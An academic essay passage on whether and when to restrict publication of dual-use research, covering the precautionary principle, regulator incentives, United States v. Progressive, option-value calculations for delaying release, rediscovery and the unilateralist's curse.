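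A third reply draws on the precautionary principle, which environmental lawyers and policymakers developed because they thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis gave too little weight to uncertain dangers. Clarke distinguishes three versions. The Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under the strongest version, from a 1994 conference on the protection of the seas, a small amount of doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is sufficiently serious.

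The strongest version of the precautionary principle ignores benefits altogether, and Clarke argues that it contradicts itself. If a country is short of energy, the principle forbids building nuclear plants because of the risk of accidents, burning more fossil fuel because of climate change, and asking people to use less energy because this could cause unrest, which leaves the country no option. Similarly, it forbids vaccine research that might help an attacker, but also forbids abandoning the research because people would go on dying of the disease.

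Clarke suggests that people often overlook this contradiction because they apply the principle to one option at a time and focus on whichever danger comes to mind most easily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. By one estimate, this caused 350 additional road deaths in the last three months of that year, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

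The bioethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues wrote a version of the principle for dual-use research in the life sciences. When there is "serious and credible concern" that such research threatens health or security, scientists must take precautions that meet the concern. Clarke finds this too vague because it can be read in three ways. It may only require scientists to weigh serious risks, as cost-benefit analysis already does. It may be meant to remind scientists who tend to overlook misuse. Or it may forbid research until every concern has been met, which leads back to the contradiction. Kuhlau's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, is closer to the milder readings, since it says that scientists should "occasionally" limit the spread of their findings.

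The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid the contradiction by requiring precautions to be proportionate. First, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the principle used to justify it must not also forbid it because of the harm it would cause. Second, it must be efficient, meaning that people should choose the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. A ban on all research into a disease could fail the first requirement, because it might let an epidemic spread. Withholding an entire paper fails the second if leaving out one paragraph would protect people equally well.

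Proportionality is the most useful of these replies because it limits what an imagined disaster can justify. A remote danger may justify showing a draft to a security expert, which is a small burden, without justifying closing a whole field of research. But proportionality doesn't determine how much evidence a team needs before it takes a burdensome step.

### Regulators' incentives and chilling effects

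So far the test has not specified who estimates the harms and benefits. Evans and colleagues do not think scientists and publishers can be left to do this entirely by themselves. Scientists may lack the classified information they need to judge a threat, and their careers depend on publishing. In 2005, *Science* published a paper on how researchers had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The US government's biosecurity board had unanimously supported publication, but the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Evans and colleagues conclude that the state should be able to stop some publications. Their clearest example is a hypothetical laboratory that finds an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox.

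They do not trust a regulator with a simple cost-benefit test either, because its incentives would distort the estimates even if its staff were honest. If a regulator allows a paper that helps someone develop a vaccine ten years later, the vaccine's makers get the credit and hardly anyone remembers the regulator. If an attacker uses the paper instead, people will ask why the regulator allowed it. The regulator therefore has reason to overestimate harms and underestimate benefits, which can greatly lower the threshold for restriction. If the true benefit is 1 and the true harm is 1,000, a regulator who halves the benefit and doubles the harm will restrict the paper when the probability of harm reaches 0.025 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

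Evans and colleagues infer this bias from the regulator's position and do not measure it. They acknowledge that governments had so far regulated dual-use research lightly, but they want the rules now being developed to guard against the bias before anyone has a reason to exploit it.

A power to censor can also discourage legitimate research, which is known as a chilling effect. If a regulator will stop any project whose expected harm seems to exceed its benefit, a biologist who cannot predict the regulator's estimates risks losing years of work. She will avoid projects that the regulator might wrongly consider dangerous, as well as those she knows are dangerous. David Resnik, whom Evans and colleagues cite, argues that the threat of censorship can have this effect even if nobody uses the power.

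Evans and colleagues reject three simple solutions. An absolute right to publish would protect publication of the smallpox recipe. Giving extra weight to scientific freedom would favour publication in some close cases, but researchers still could not predict how a regulator would weigh the other considerations. Requiring compelling evidence of danger before any censorship would only postpone the problem, because work would continue until someone found that evidence, and a researcher could then lose the project.

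They prefer to borrow two safeguards from free speech law. The first is the separation of powers. Legislators have an incentive to suppress dissent, so many countries let independent judges strike down laws that restrict speech. A body that regulates research should likewise be independent of agencies under short-term electoral pressure, and governments should appoint its staff in a way that gives them less reason to exaggerate danger. The US biosecurity board lacked this independence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, coordinated the board, sponsored some of the research the board advised on, and dismissed its original members in 2014. This conflict of interest would probably favour research, because a sponsor has reason to play down the dangers of what it funds, so a regulator needs independence to protect against understating danger as well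 as exaggerating it.

The second safeguard is strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply when the government restricts speech because of its content. The restriction must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to that interest, and be the least restrictive means available. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules about the time, place or manner of speech. Evans and colleagues suggest that research regulators should likewise meet a stricter standard for more intrusive measures. Suppressing information could then be harder to justify than withdrawing funds.

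They think that most censorship of dual-use research would be based on content, but that some of it resembles a rule about timing. The botulinum sequence, for example, appeared in 2015, once researchers knew an antitoxin worked. A restriction that ends when a defence exists is easier to justify as narrowly tailored than an indefinite one. The test makes decisions more predictable, but officials still have to judge what counts as compelling. The test also protects only what the law treats as speech, and lawyers dispute whether that includes model weights.

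### Scanlon's test

Strict scrutiny does not determine which dangers a government may cite, so Evans and colleagues turn to a 1972 paper by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In Scanlon's contractualist theory, rules are assessed by whether free and equal people could reasonably refuse to live under them. His main example is a law against distributing instructions for making explosives from everyday materials. Most people would accept such a law because the instructions could help someone kill. But revolutionary speeches can also lead to killing, and if a risk of violence were enough to justify censorship, a government could silence its most radical critics.

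Scanlon distinguishes the two cases by how the speech leads to harm. A speech in favour of revolution causes violence by persuading its listeners that violence is right. A government that bans it decides which arguments they may hear and take seriously. People who regard themselves as capable of making up their own minds can reasonably refuse to give a government that power. Bomb-making instructions give the means of violence to people who have already decided to use it, without persuading anyone. If the instructions are banned, citizens can still hear every argument for and against violence, criticise the government and form their own opinions, so they have much less reason to reject the ban. Evans and colleagues compare such a ban to a restriction on dangerous goods. The law must still be strictly tailored to preventing harm, so that officials cannot use it as a cover for political censorship.

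Evans and colleagues put technical data for making a pandemic pathogen in the same category as the bomb instructions. They contrast this with the case of officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who tried in 2003 to suppress data on the human causes and harmful effects of climate change. Those data were "dangerous" only to people who opposed action on the climate, and a government cannot count that as a danger under the test. If researchers know that a regulator can cite only dangers such as mass killing, they can also predict its decisions better, which should reduce the chilling effect.

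The test assumes that wanting to commit mass murder for a political cause is not a reasonable ground for objecting to a restriction. Evans and colleagues admit that someone could dispute this, but answer that the whole debate about dual-use research already assumes it. A more practical limitation is that the test considers the kind of danger but not its probability. It would allow a ban on data that had a one-in-a-billion chance of helping to start a pandemic, because a pandemic is the kind of danger that can justify a restriction. The test therefore offers no protection against a regulator who greatly overestimates a biological threat, although it can stop a government from using an expected-value calculation to suppress its critics.

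Scanlon later revised the theory. In his 1972 paper, people's autonomy as thinkers set a firm limit on what governments could do. By 1978, he treated autonomy as a good that governments should promote. Other goods can in principle outweigh it, which makes the distinction between advocacy and instructions less absolute. Evans and colleagues rely on the earlier version and say that it was not Scanlon's final view.

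### Self-restraint and coercion

An author needs less evidence to withhold a paper than a state needs to ban it. Suppose again that withholding a paper loses a benefit of 1 and that misuse would cause a harm of 1,000. The author can reasonably withhold it if the probability of misuse is above 0.1 per cent. A state ban loses the same benefit, but it may also discourage other researchers and create a power that a later government could abuse. If these further harms come to 9, the total loss is 10 and the threshold rises to 1 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but the further harms of coercion are real, and an author who withholds a paper voluntarily mostly avoids them.

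John Forge, another contributor to *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, thinks that scientists have special responsibilities because their work affects other people so deeply, and that they can be to blame for harms they should have foreseen. Similarly, a railway guard who forgets to check that a carriage door is closed is to blame if a passenger falls out, but a passer-by who failed to check would not be. Forge gives freedom of research no special status. If a project has benefits but might be used for harm, he would control its results tightly and share them only with trusted colleagues.

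However, scientists may not be the best judges of these harms. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) proposes dividing the responsibility between scientists and others who are likely to analyse the risks more thoroughly and with less bias. An author can be biased towards publishing because it helps her career, or towards silence because she fears blame.

*Dangerous Minds* (Vanzant, 2010) compares voluntary review by scientists with enforceable orders. Voluntary review raises no constitutional problem in the United States, because the government does not prevent anyone from publishing, and scientists are more likely to follow standards they have helped to write. But nobody can compel an author to comply, and one person who disagrees can put the material online. The government may also have intelligence about a threat that it cannot share with the author.

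Vanzant sees the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as a possible model for enforcement. The Act allows the US Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret for up to a year and to renew the order indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys may lose the patent, go to prison for up to two years and pay a fine of up to $10,000. Vanzant considers a similar law for biology, with secrecy orders lasting a year or less to give the government time to prepare defences. This would place a considerable burden on researchers, who would have to submit every proposed publication for review, including the great majority that posed no danger. Vanzant also doubts whether Congress has the power to pass such a law.

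*The Limits of Government Regulation of Science* gives a legal reason for the same doubt. The US biosecurity board did not violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech when it asked two journals to redact their H5N1 papers, because the journals could refuse. Forcing them to comply would usually have been an unconstitutional "prior restraint", an order that stops speech before anyone has heard it. The state would need a compelling interest to justify one, and the main considerations would be whether the information posed a genuine security risk and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. The article recommends leaving future decisions to review committees at research institutions, modelled on those that oversee experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Such committees are independent of the author and less able than a national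 regulator to silence an entire field.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Nobody knew how much harm the article would cause. Howard Morland had written it using public sources and interviews, to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

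The judge, Robert Warren, thought that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it would not enable just anyone to build one, since this also requires great industrial resources and expertise. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war, in which the right to publish would be of no use to anyone. In March 1979 he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that prevented the magazine from publishing the restricted technical material.

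Warren's reasoning is close to Rudner's. He required less evidence of danger because wrongly allowing publication would be so much worse than wrongly preventing it. His reasoning is also open to the objection about enormous harms, because almost any information about nuclear weapons could be said to make nuclear war slightly more likely. He weakened that objection somewhat by identifying a specific way the article might help a specific kind of reader. The order largely fits Scanlon's distinction, since it covered technical details and Warren saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. Morland disagreed, because he thought people had to understand the technical details to challenge what officials told them.

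Vanzant cites the case as a precedent for stopping the publication of highly dangerous information, and quotes the court as suggesting that recombinant DNA might one day produce means of destruction that ought not to be published. The case is a weak precedent for biology, because Warren relied on a law that applies only to nuclear information and issued only a preliminary injunction. In September 1979, while the magazine's appeal was pending, another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

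## Irreversible publication and the value of waiting

The order against *The Progressive* was preliminary, so it blocked the article only until the courts could hear the full case. The magazine could still have printed the article if it had won, but no court could have undone publication if the magazine had printed first and lost. The expected-value test does not account for this difference because it compares publishing a result now with never publishing it. It leaves out a team's option to wait, learn more, and then decide.

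The difference is not absolute. A withheld result can leak, another group may publish it first, and a team that breaks up may never return to its manuscript. A published result can also stop being dangerous, as an article explaining a software flaw does once everyone has repaired the flaw. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* therefore treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the effects would fade by themselves and whether people could undo them. Publishing detailed instructions for making a toxin is nearly irreversible, and so is releasing model weights once strangers have copied them.

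### Option value

Option value is the extra worth of a choice that people can still change after learning more. Two papers introduced the idea into environmental economics in 1974. One of them, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined land development. In their example, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the authorities can preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They can still log the forest later if they preserve it now, but they cannot get it back once it is logged. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should reduce the expected benefit of logging to account for the options it destroys.

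In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future value with its average and then compare the options. Henry proved that this makes them choose the irreversible option too often. The result holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome.

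Anthony Fisher later stated general conditions for option value, which Sunstein quotes. Future costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one option must be irreversible. When these conditions hold, the reversible option is worth more than a simple comparison of average outcomes suggests.

An irreversible choice can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise, since a large enough immediate benefit can outweigh the lost option. ("Quasi-option value" was the original name, which distinguished the idea from an older one that depends on people's dislike of risk.)

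### A two-period example

Suppose publishing a result brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the result is dangerous, in which case publishing it at any time causes a harm of 150. If the team waits one period, it will learn whether the result is dangerous.

| Choice | Value if safe (90%) | Value if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
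| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 10 | 10 − 150 = −140 | −5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now brings benefits of 20 and an expected harm of 15, for an expected net value of 5. A team that compared this only with never publishing would go ahead. But waiting is better, with a value of 9, because the team gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the harm completely.

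If the team learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same 10 per cent risk in the second period with only one period of benefit left. Publishing then is worth 10 minus 15, or −5, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never publishing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0, and publishing now is the best choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, similarly argues that postponing an ordinary investment is worthwhile only if the investor expects to learn about its returns.

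Fisher defines option value as the difference between deciding after the uncertainty is resolved and deciding on the averages beforehand:

E[max(publish, withhold)] − max(E[publish], E[withhold])

Here E means the expected value, and both terms apply to the second period, after the team has waited. The first term is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. The second is the larger of −5 and 0, which is 0. The option value is the difference, 9. It can never be negative, because a team that knows the truth can always make the choice it would have made without knowing it.

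The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, recommends a different measure. It subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting, which gives 9 − 5 = 4. This is the most the team should give up for the chance to wait and learn. Fisher and Hanemann's larger figure, 9, is subtracted from the value of the irreversible choice when a team has ignored the possibility of learning. Publishing now is then worth −4, which is less than 0, so the team correctly chooses to wait. But a team that has already valued waiting at 9 must not add the option value again, because that would count the same advantage twice.

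In general terms, if *B* is the benefit per period, *H* the harm and *p* the probability that the result is dangerous, publishing now is worth 2*B* − *pH* and waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is better when *p* > *B*/(*H* − *B*), which is 7.1 per cent with the example's numbers. Never publishing is better than publishing now only when *p* > 2*B*/*H*, or 13.3 per cent. A team therefore needs less evidence of danger to justify a short delay that will settle the question than to justify never publishing.

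Accounting for option value still requires a good estimate of the danger. If the chance of danger were 5 per cent instead of 10, publishing now would be worth 12.5 and waiting 9.5. In environmental economics, the OECD found few attempts to measure option value in practice. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty about their value justified preserving more of them. But the uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forests' value, such as how to count their benefits to other countries.

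### What a delay must produce

A delay is justified by what people will learn or build during it. In the example, the team was certain to learn the truth. Suppose instead that an outside laboratory has promised to test the result but may not finish in time, in which case the team withholds the result and gets 0. Waiting is then worth 9 times the chance that the laboratory finishes, which exceeds 5 only if that chance is above about 56 per cent.

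The test must also be accurate enough. Suppose it always passes a safe result but detects only half of the dangerous ones. The team still gets an expected benefit of 9 from safe results, but it has a 5 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous one, at a net loss of 140. This reduces the value of waiting by 7, to 2, so the team should publish now. Waiting is better only if the test detects more than about 71 per cent of dangerous results. A delay for further study may therefore be worse than no delay if the study is unlikely to reveal the danger.

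Building a defence can justify a delay even if nobody learns whether the result is dangerous. Suppose defenders use the first period to develop a treatment that would reduce the harm from 150 to 30. Publishing in the second period is then worth 10 minus 3, or 7, which is more than the 5 from publishing now. With these numbers, the defence must bring the harm below 50 to make the delay worthwhile. Defenders can usually prepare only if someone tells them what to prepare for, so a team that shows its result to nobody may waste a defender-first window.

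### Learning by releasing

Sometimes people can learn about a danger only by taking the risk. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish "independent" learning, which comes from research or the passage of time, from "dependent" learning, which comes from the action itself. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without cutting down the forest, but an oil company may have to drill wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast. The case for taking some of an irreversible action now is stronger if that is the only way to learn about its consequences.

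In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) applies this argument to AI. In his model, harms may appear only when people use AI in the real world, and wider use makes them more likely to appear, so a regulator learns nothing by waiting. Suppose that adopting a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30 per cent chance that it also causes a harm of 5 in each. The first period has an expected value of 1 minus 1.5, or −0.5. But if full adoption reveals whether the system is harmful, the regulator can stop a harmful system after the first period and let a safe one continue, which gives the second period an expected value of 0.7. The total is 0.2, so adoption is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

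The answer changes if nobody can reverse the adoption, because the expected loss then occurs in both periods, for a total of −1. Gans finds that irreversibility restores the case for caution, although limited early adoption can still be best because it reveals some of the danger while committing society to less of it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more cautious. They model a society that learns about the risks over time, and recommend gradual adoption that speeds up later. Gans attributes the disagreement to their assumption that learning takes time but does not require adoption.

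Whether researchers can learn about a danger without releasing the technology depends on the danger. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But researchers can test an antitoxin without publishing a method for making the toxin. Publication is also a poor way to learn about harm, because an attacker may use the method years later or without anyone tracing the attack to the paper, and the team cannot withdraw the method if the outcome is bad.

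A small release can sometimes provide most of the information at much less risk. Fisher and Hanemann explain that the right amount of development depends on how quickly the information gained from each further step diminishes. If the first few wells show whether there is oil, a company does not need to drill a hundred. Controlled access lets an AI laboratory learn in a similar way. Gans's commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends running small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

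### Precaution and the prospect of better science

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether ordinary economic theory supports the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle. They compared waiting for better science before making sacrifices ("learn then act") with taking precautions first ("act then learn").

The term "waiting" can be confusing when applied to publication. In climate policy, waiting for evidence is usually the riskier choice because greenhouse gas emissions continue in the meantime. Waiting to publish a dual-use paper is a precaution, since the paper is withheld. An argument against waiting in climate policy may therefore support delaying publication.

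In Gollier and colleagues' model, people consume a product in two periods. The product may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has accumulated. Between the periods, scientists learn more about its toxicity. Because people expect this knowledge to improve their later decisions, they worry less about the future and are more willing to consume now. But their later exposure will depend on what the scientists find, which makes the future more variable and gives them a reason to be careful now.

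People's attitudes to risk determine which effect is stronger. If *v* is the satisfaction people get from a level of consumption, their risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike a gamble, and their prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when their future becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues show that, for small risks or risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of better science justifies consuming less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In one common family of satisfaction functions, this requires a standard measure of risk aversion to be below 1. Estimates of that measure range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may or may not hold.

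Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. In one simulation where prudence was high enough, raising the amount of information people expected from none to the highest level tested reduced the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4. When nobody could remove the accumulated product, the same change reduced it from 10 to less than 2. But when prudence was too low, irreversibility and expected information had opposing effects, and expecting more information sometimes increased early consumption.

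Publishing a single paper is a simpler decision than the one this model describes, because its authors choose only once whether to release a given result, as Henry's planners chose whether to build a road. The model is more relevant to a laboratory that releases many related results, each of which adds to what attackers can do. In that case, expecting science to improve is not enough to show that the laboratory should release less now.

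### Irreversible losses on both sides

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a paper would help doctors treat a disease, some patients may die before it is published. If a paper describes a flaw in widely used software, attackers who already know about it can break into unpatched systems during the delay, and publishing later will not recover the stolen records. Sunstein makes this objection to precaution in general. Time runs in only one direction, so every decision is irreversible in a narrow sense. A country that delays drilling for oil for five years permanently loses the use of that oil during those years.

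Irreversibility alone cannot settle a decision. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody takes special precautions to save one. To justify precautions, the loss also has to be large. In his view, waiting to learn more makes sense only if people lose very little by waiting.

The two-period example can include these losses. Suppose an epidemic is spreading and publication would bring a benefit of 20 in the first period and 10 in the second. Publishing now is worth 30 minus 15, or 15, while waiting is still worth only 9. If the other numbers stay the same, waiting is better only when the first period's benefit is below 14. Sunstein's threshold is too strict for this case, because waiting can be the better choice even when the team loses a large benefit by it. But the team must count the people who would die during the delay, just as it counts the possible victims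 of an attack.

The remaining asymmetry is that if the team waits for one period, it loses that period's benefit but can still publish, whereas once it publishes, it can no longer withhold the work. Even this advantage of waiting disappears if publication would help only for a short time. For example, a treatment that is useful only during the present epidemic may have no value by the time the test is finished.

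### Delays that continue without a reason

A restriction can also outlast the danger that justified it, because it stays in place until someone notices that circumstances have changed and takes responsibility for lifting it. The fear of blame that biases regulators towards imposing a restriction also discourages them from ending it. Some people may also profit from the restriction. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can misuse precaution for demagogy or to protect domestic industries from competition. A company could similarly keep a rival's method out of print by repeatedly saying that more research is needed.

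One remedy is to make the restriction expire unless someone renews it and gives new reasons, so that it takes effort to continue the secrecy rather than to end it. An expiry date makes little difference if renewal is easy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, for example, officials can renew a one-year order indefinitely, so the expiry date guarantees only that they will review the case.

However, automatic release could cause irreversible harm if a result is still dangerous when the period ends and, through an administrative mistake, nobody renews the restriction. For the most dangerous results, it may be safer to make the review automatic and let the reviewers decide when to release them. The restriction could then last longer than it should, so the reviewers should publish their reasons for extending it.

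A request to wait for evidence can also be repeated forever, even if it is reasonable each time. Suppose a team has a result whose publication would bring a benefit of 10 in each of three periods, with a single 10 per cent chance of a harm of 150. Publishing at once is worth 30 minus 15, or 15. A laboratory promises to find out within one period whether the harm would occur, which makes waiting worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, so the team waits. The laboratory misses its deadline and makes the same promise again. With two periods left, publishing is worth 5 and waiting 9, so the team waits again. The laboratory misses the second deadline too. With one period left, publishing is worth −5, so the team withholds the result for good. The team made the better choice at every stage according to its own estimates, but it gained nothing and gave up the expected value of 15 from publishing at once.

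The team's mistake was to trust the second promise as fully as the first. A missed deadline is evidence that the next one may also be missed. With two periods left, waiting is worthwhile only if the laboratory has more than a 56 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a team that had just seen it fail might reasonably put the chance lower. If so, the team should have published and accepted the 10 per cent risk. If the chance of danger were 20 per cent, publishing with two periods left would be worth −10, and the team should keep withholding the result even without a reliable promise of evidence. But its reason would then be the danger, and it should say so instead of claiming that evidence is coming.

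### A test, a date and a condition for release

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution against irreversible harm as giving something up to keep things as they are while people learn more. Someone who proposes delaying publication should therefore say what people will learn during the delay, when they will learn it, and what will happen then.

A test is a reason to delay publication only if its result could change the decision. Before the delay begins, the team should write down which findings would lead it to publish and which would lead it to keep withholding. The group that withheld the botulinum sequence needed to know whether an existing antitoxin blocked the strain, which a laboratory could test. A team that withholds a result "until we understand the risks better" has not identified a question that a test could answer. If the team is delaying to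 build a defence, it needs a way to check that the defence works and that enough people have it.

The date should depend on how long the test or the defence will take and what people lose in the meantime. In the three-period example, learning the truth after one period is worth 18, but learning it after two is worth only 9, less than publishing at once. The same test can therefore justify a short delay but not a long one.

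The condition for release should cover a test that fails or never takes place. A team with a new toxin might announce that it will withhold the genetic sequence until 1 June while an independent laboratory tests the available antitoxins. If one works, the team will publish the sequence. If none does, it will withhold the sequence for another year and share it only with approved laboratories developing a new antitoxin. If the laboratory has not finished by 1 June, outside reviewers will decide whether to publish using the evidence available then, without assuming that the test will be finished soon. The announcement should also name events that would end the delay early. If another group publishes the sequence in March, for example, the team has little reason to wait until June.

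## Whom a restriction delays: rediscovery, substitutes and independent publishers

The two-period example assumed that a result stays secret for as long as the team withholds it. But if a substitute is available, the restriction delays only the people who cannot get the substitute. A team therefore needs to know who could get the result another way and how long that would take.

### When someone else may publish first

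In the example, publishing now was worth 5, and waiting one period to learn whether the result was dangerous was worth 9. Suppose that, if the result is dangerous, there is a 50 per cent chance that another group will release it during the wait. That release would cause the same harm of 150 and bring one period's benefit of 10, for a net loss of 140. The result has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the chance of this loss is 5 per cent, which lowers the value of waiting by 7, to 2. The team should therefore publish now. Publishing now is better than waiting whenever the chance that another group would release a dangerous result is above about 29 per cent.

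In general, if *r* is the probability that someone else would release a dangerous result during the wait, waiting is better when *p*(1 − *r*) > *B*/(*H* − *B*). This is the earlier condition with *p* multiplied by 1 − *r*, so a 50 per cent chance of rediscovery has the same effect on the decision as halving the chance of danger. With that chance of rediscovery, the team should wait only if it puts the chance of danger above 14.3 per cent, instead of 7.1 per cent. If another group is certain to release the result during the wait, waiting prevents no harm and loses the first period's benefit of 10.

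Delaying publication can be worthwhile even when another group is certain to rediscover the result, if defenders use the time. Suppose again that during the first period they develop a treatment that reduces the harm from 150 to 30. If the result is dangerous, a release by another group then causes a net loss of 20, so waiting is worth 9 minus 2, or 7, which is still more than 5. A team that expects a rival to publish soon may therefore have a good reason to wait for a defence, even though it has little reason to wait for a better estimate of the danger.

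Researchers often argue that they may as well publish because someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" To see why in the example, suppose two laboratories hold the result and each thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of releasing it. Each compares 5 with 2 and publishes because it fears the other will, although the outcome would have been worth 9 if they had agreed to wait.

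*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) adds that other researchers may imitate those who abstain, whereas the belief that someone else will do the work anyway weakens accountability throughout a field. But others may copy them only in part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI laboratories. When one laboratory almost stops its research, its rivals cut the share of resources they spend on research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe falls by 27 per cent as much as it would under a common rule. The model covers the speed of research, not publication, but a laboratory that withholds a paper on its own faces a similar problem.

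A rule for a whole field cannot bind a hostile government's laboratory, and nobody can recall papers already in print. It therefore seems reasonable for a team to count substitutes that no shared rule could prevent, and to leave out those that will appear only if other groups reason as it does. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the usual argument from marginal risk, that a paper adds little to the existing literature. Their approach avoids the problem of cumulative risk, but it is harder to defend for a single paper that mostly repeats publicly available work.

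### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can benefit very unequally from the same paper, even if they read it on the same day. Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine which side gains more.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from one another. They also gain little if they cannot understand the paper or lack the equipment to apply it. Those who gain most are able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what researchers release. A new scientific insight helps skilled groups that had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled groups, since a strong team could write its own from the paper. Trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

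The same considerations apply to defenders, but a defence must also exist and people must adopt it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody had noticed the one being reported, but it adds little when a technology has only one obvious misuse. Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other, as when attackers learn how to evade a detector by studying its design.

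On these criteria, disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers limited protection.

Other fields have no equivalent of a patch. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only full fix was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering favours attackers even more strongly, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a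 better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a 2019 dispute over whether to publish AI systems that generate text. Both sides had borrowed terms and many of their conclusions from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these conclusions apply to AI, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change than software. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update cannot change.

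Automatic detection could help, but attackers can train their systems to avoid it. In experiments with Grover, a system that writes fake news articles, filtering out the articles that a detector recognised left ones that were harder to detect. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch a faked voice, a company might have to monitor private calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real callers. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose many AI researchers would probably have made the discovery themselves, so they would learn little from its publication.

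Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They support this with examples but no measurements. They consider only deliberate misuse and its prevention, and leave out how openness contributes to science and economic growth. Their conclusion is weakest for AI systems that find software flaws, because programmers can patch those flaws, although a patch only protects people once they have tested and installed it.

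### The unilateralist's curse

If several groups hold the same result and any of them can publish it, the group with the most favourable view of publication decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees. He mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. Like his colleagues, he wants what is best for everyone, but he has misjudged the danger.

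Suppose that releasing a result would do more harm than good, and that each of five groups independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the result is 41 per cent. With ten groups it is 65 per cent. For *N* groups that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance of a release is

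1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

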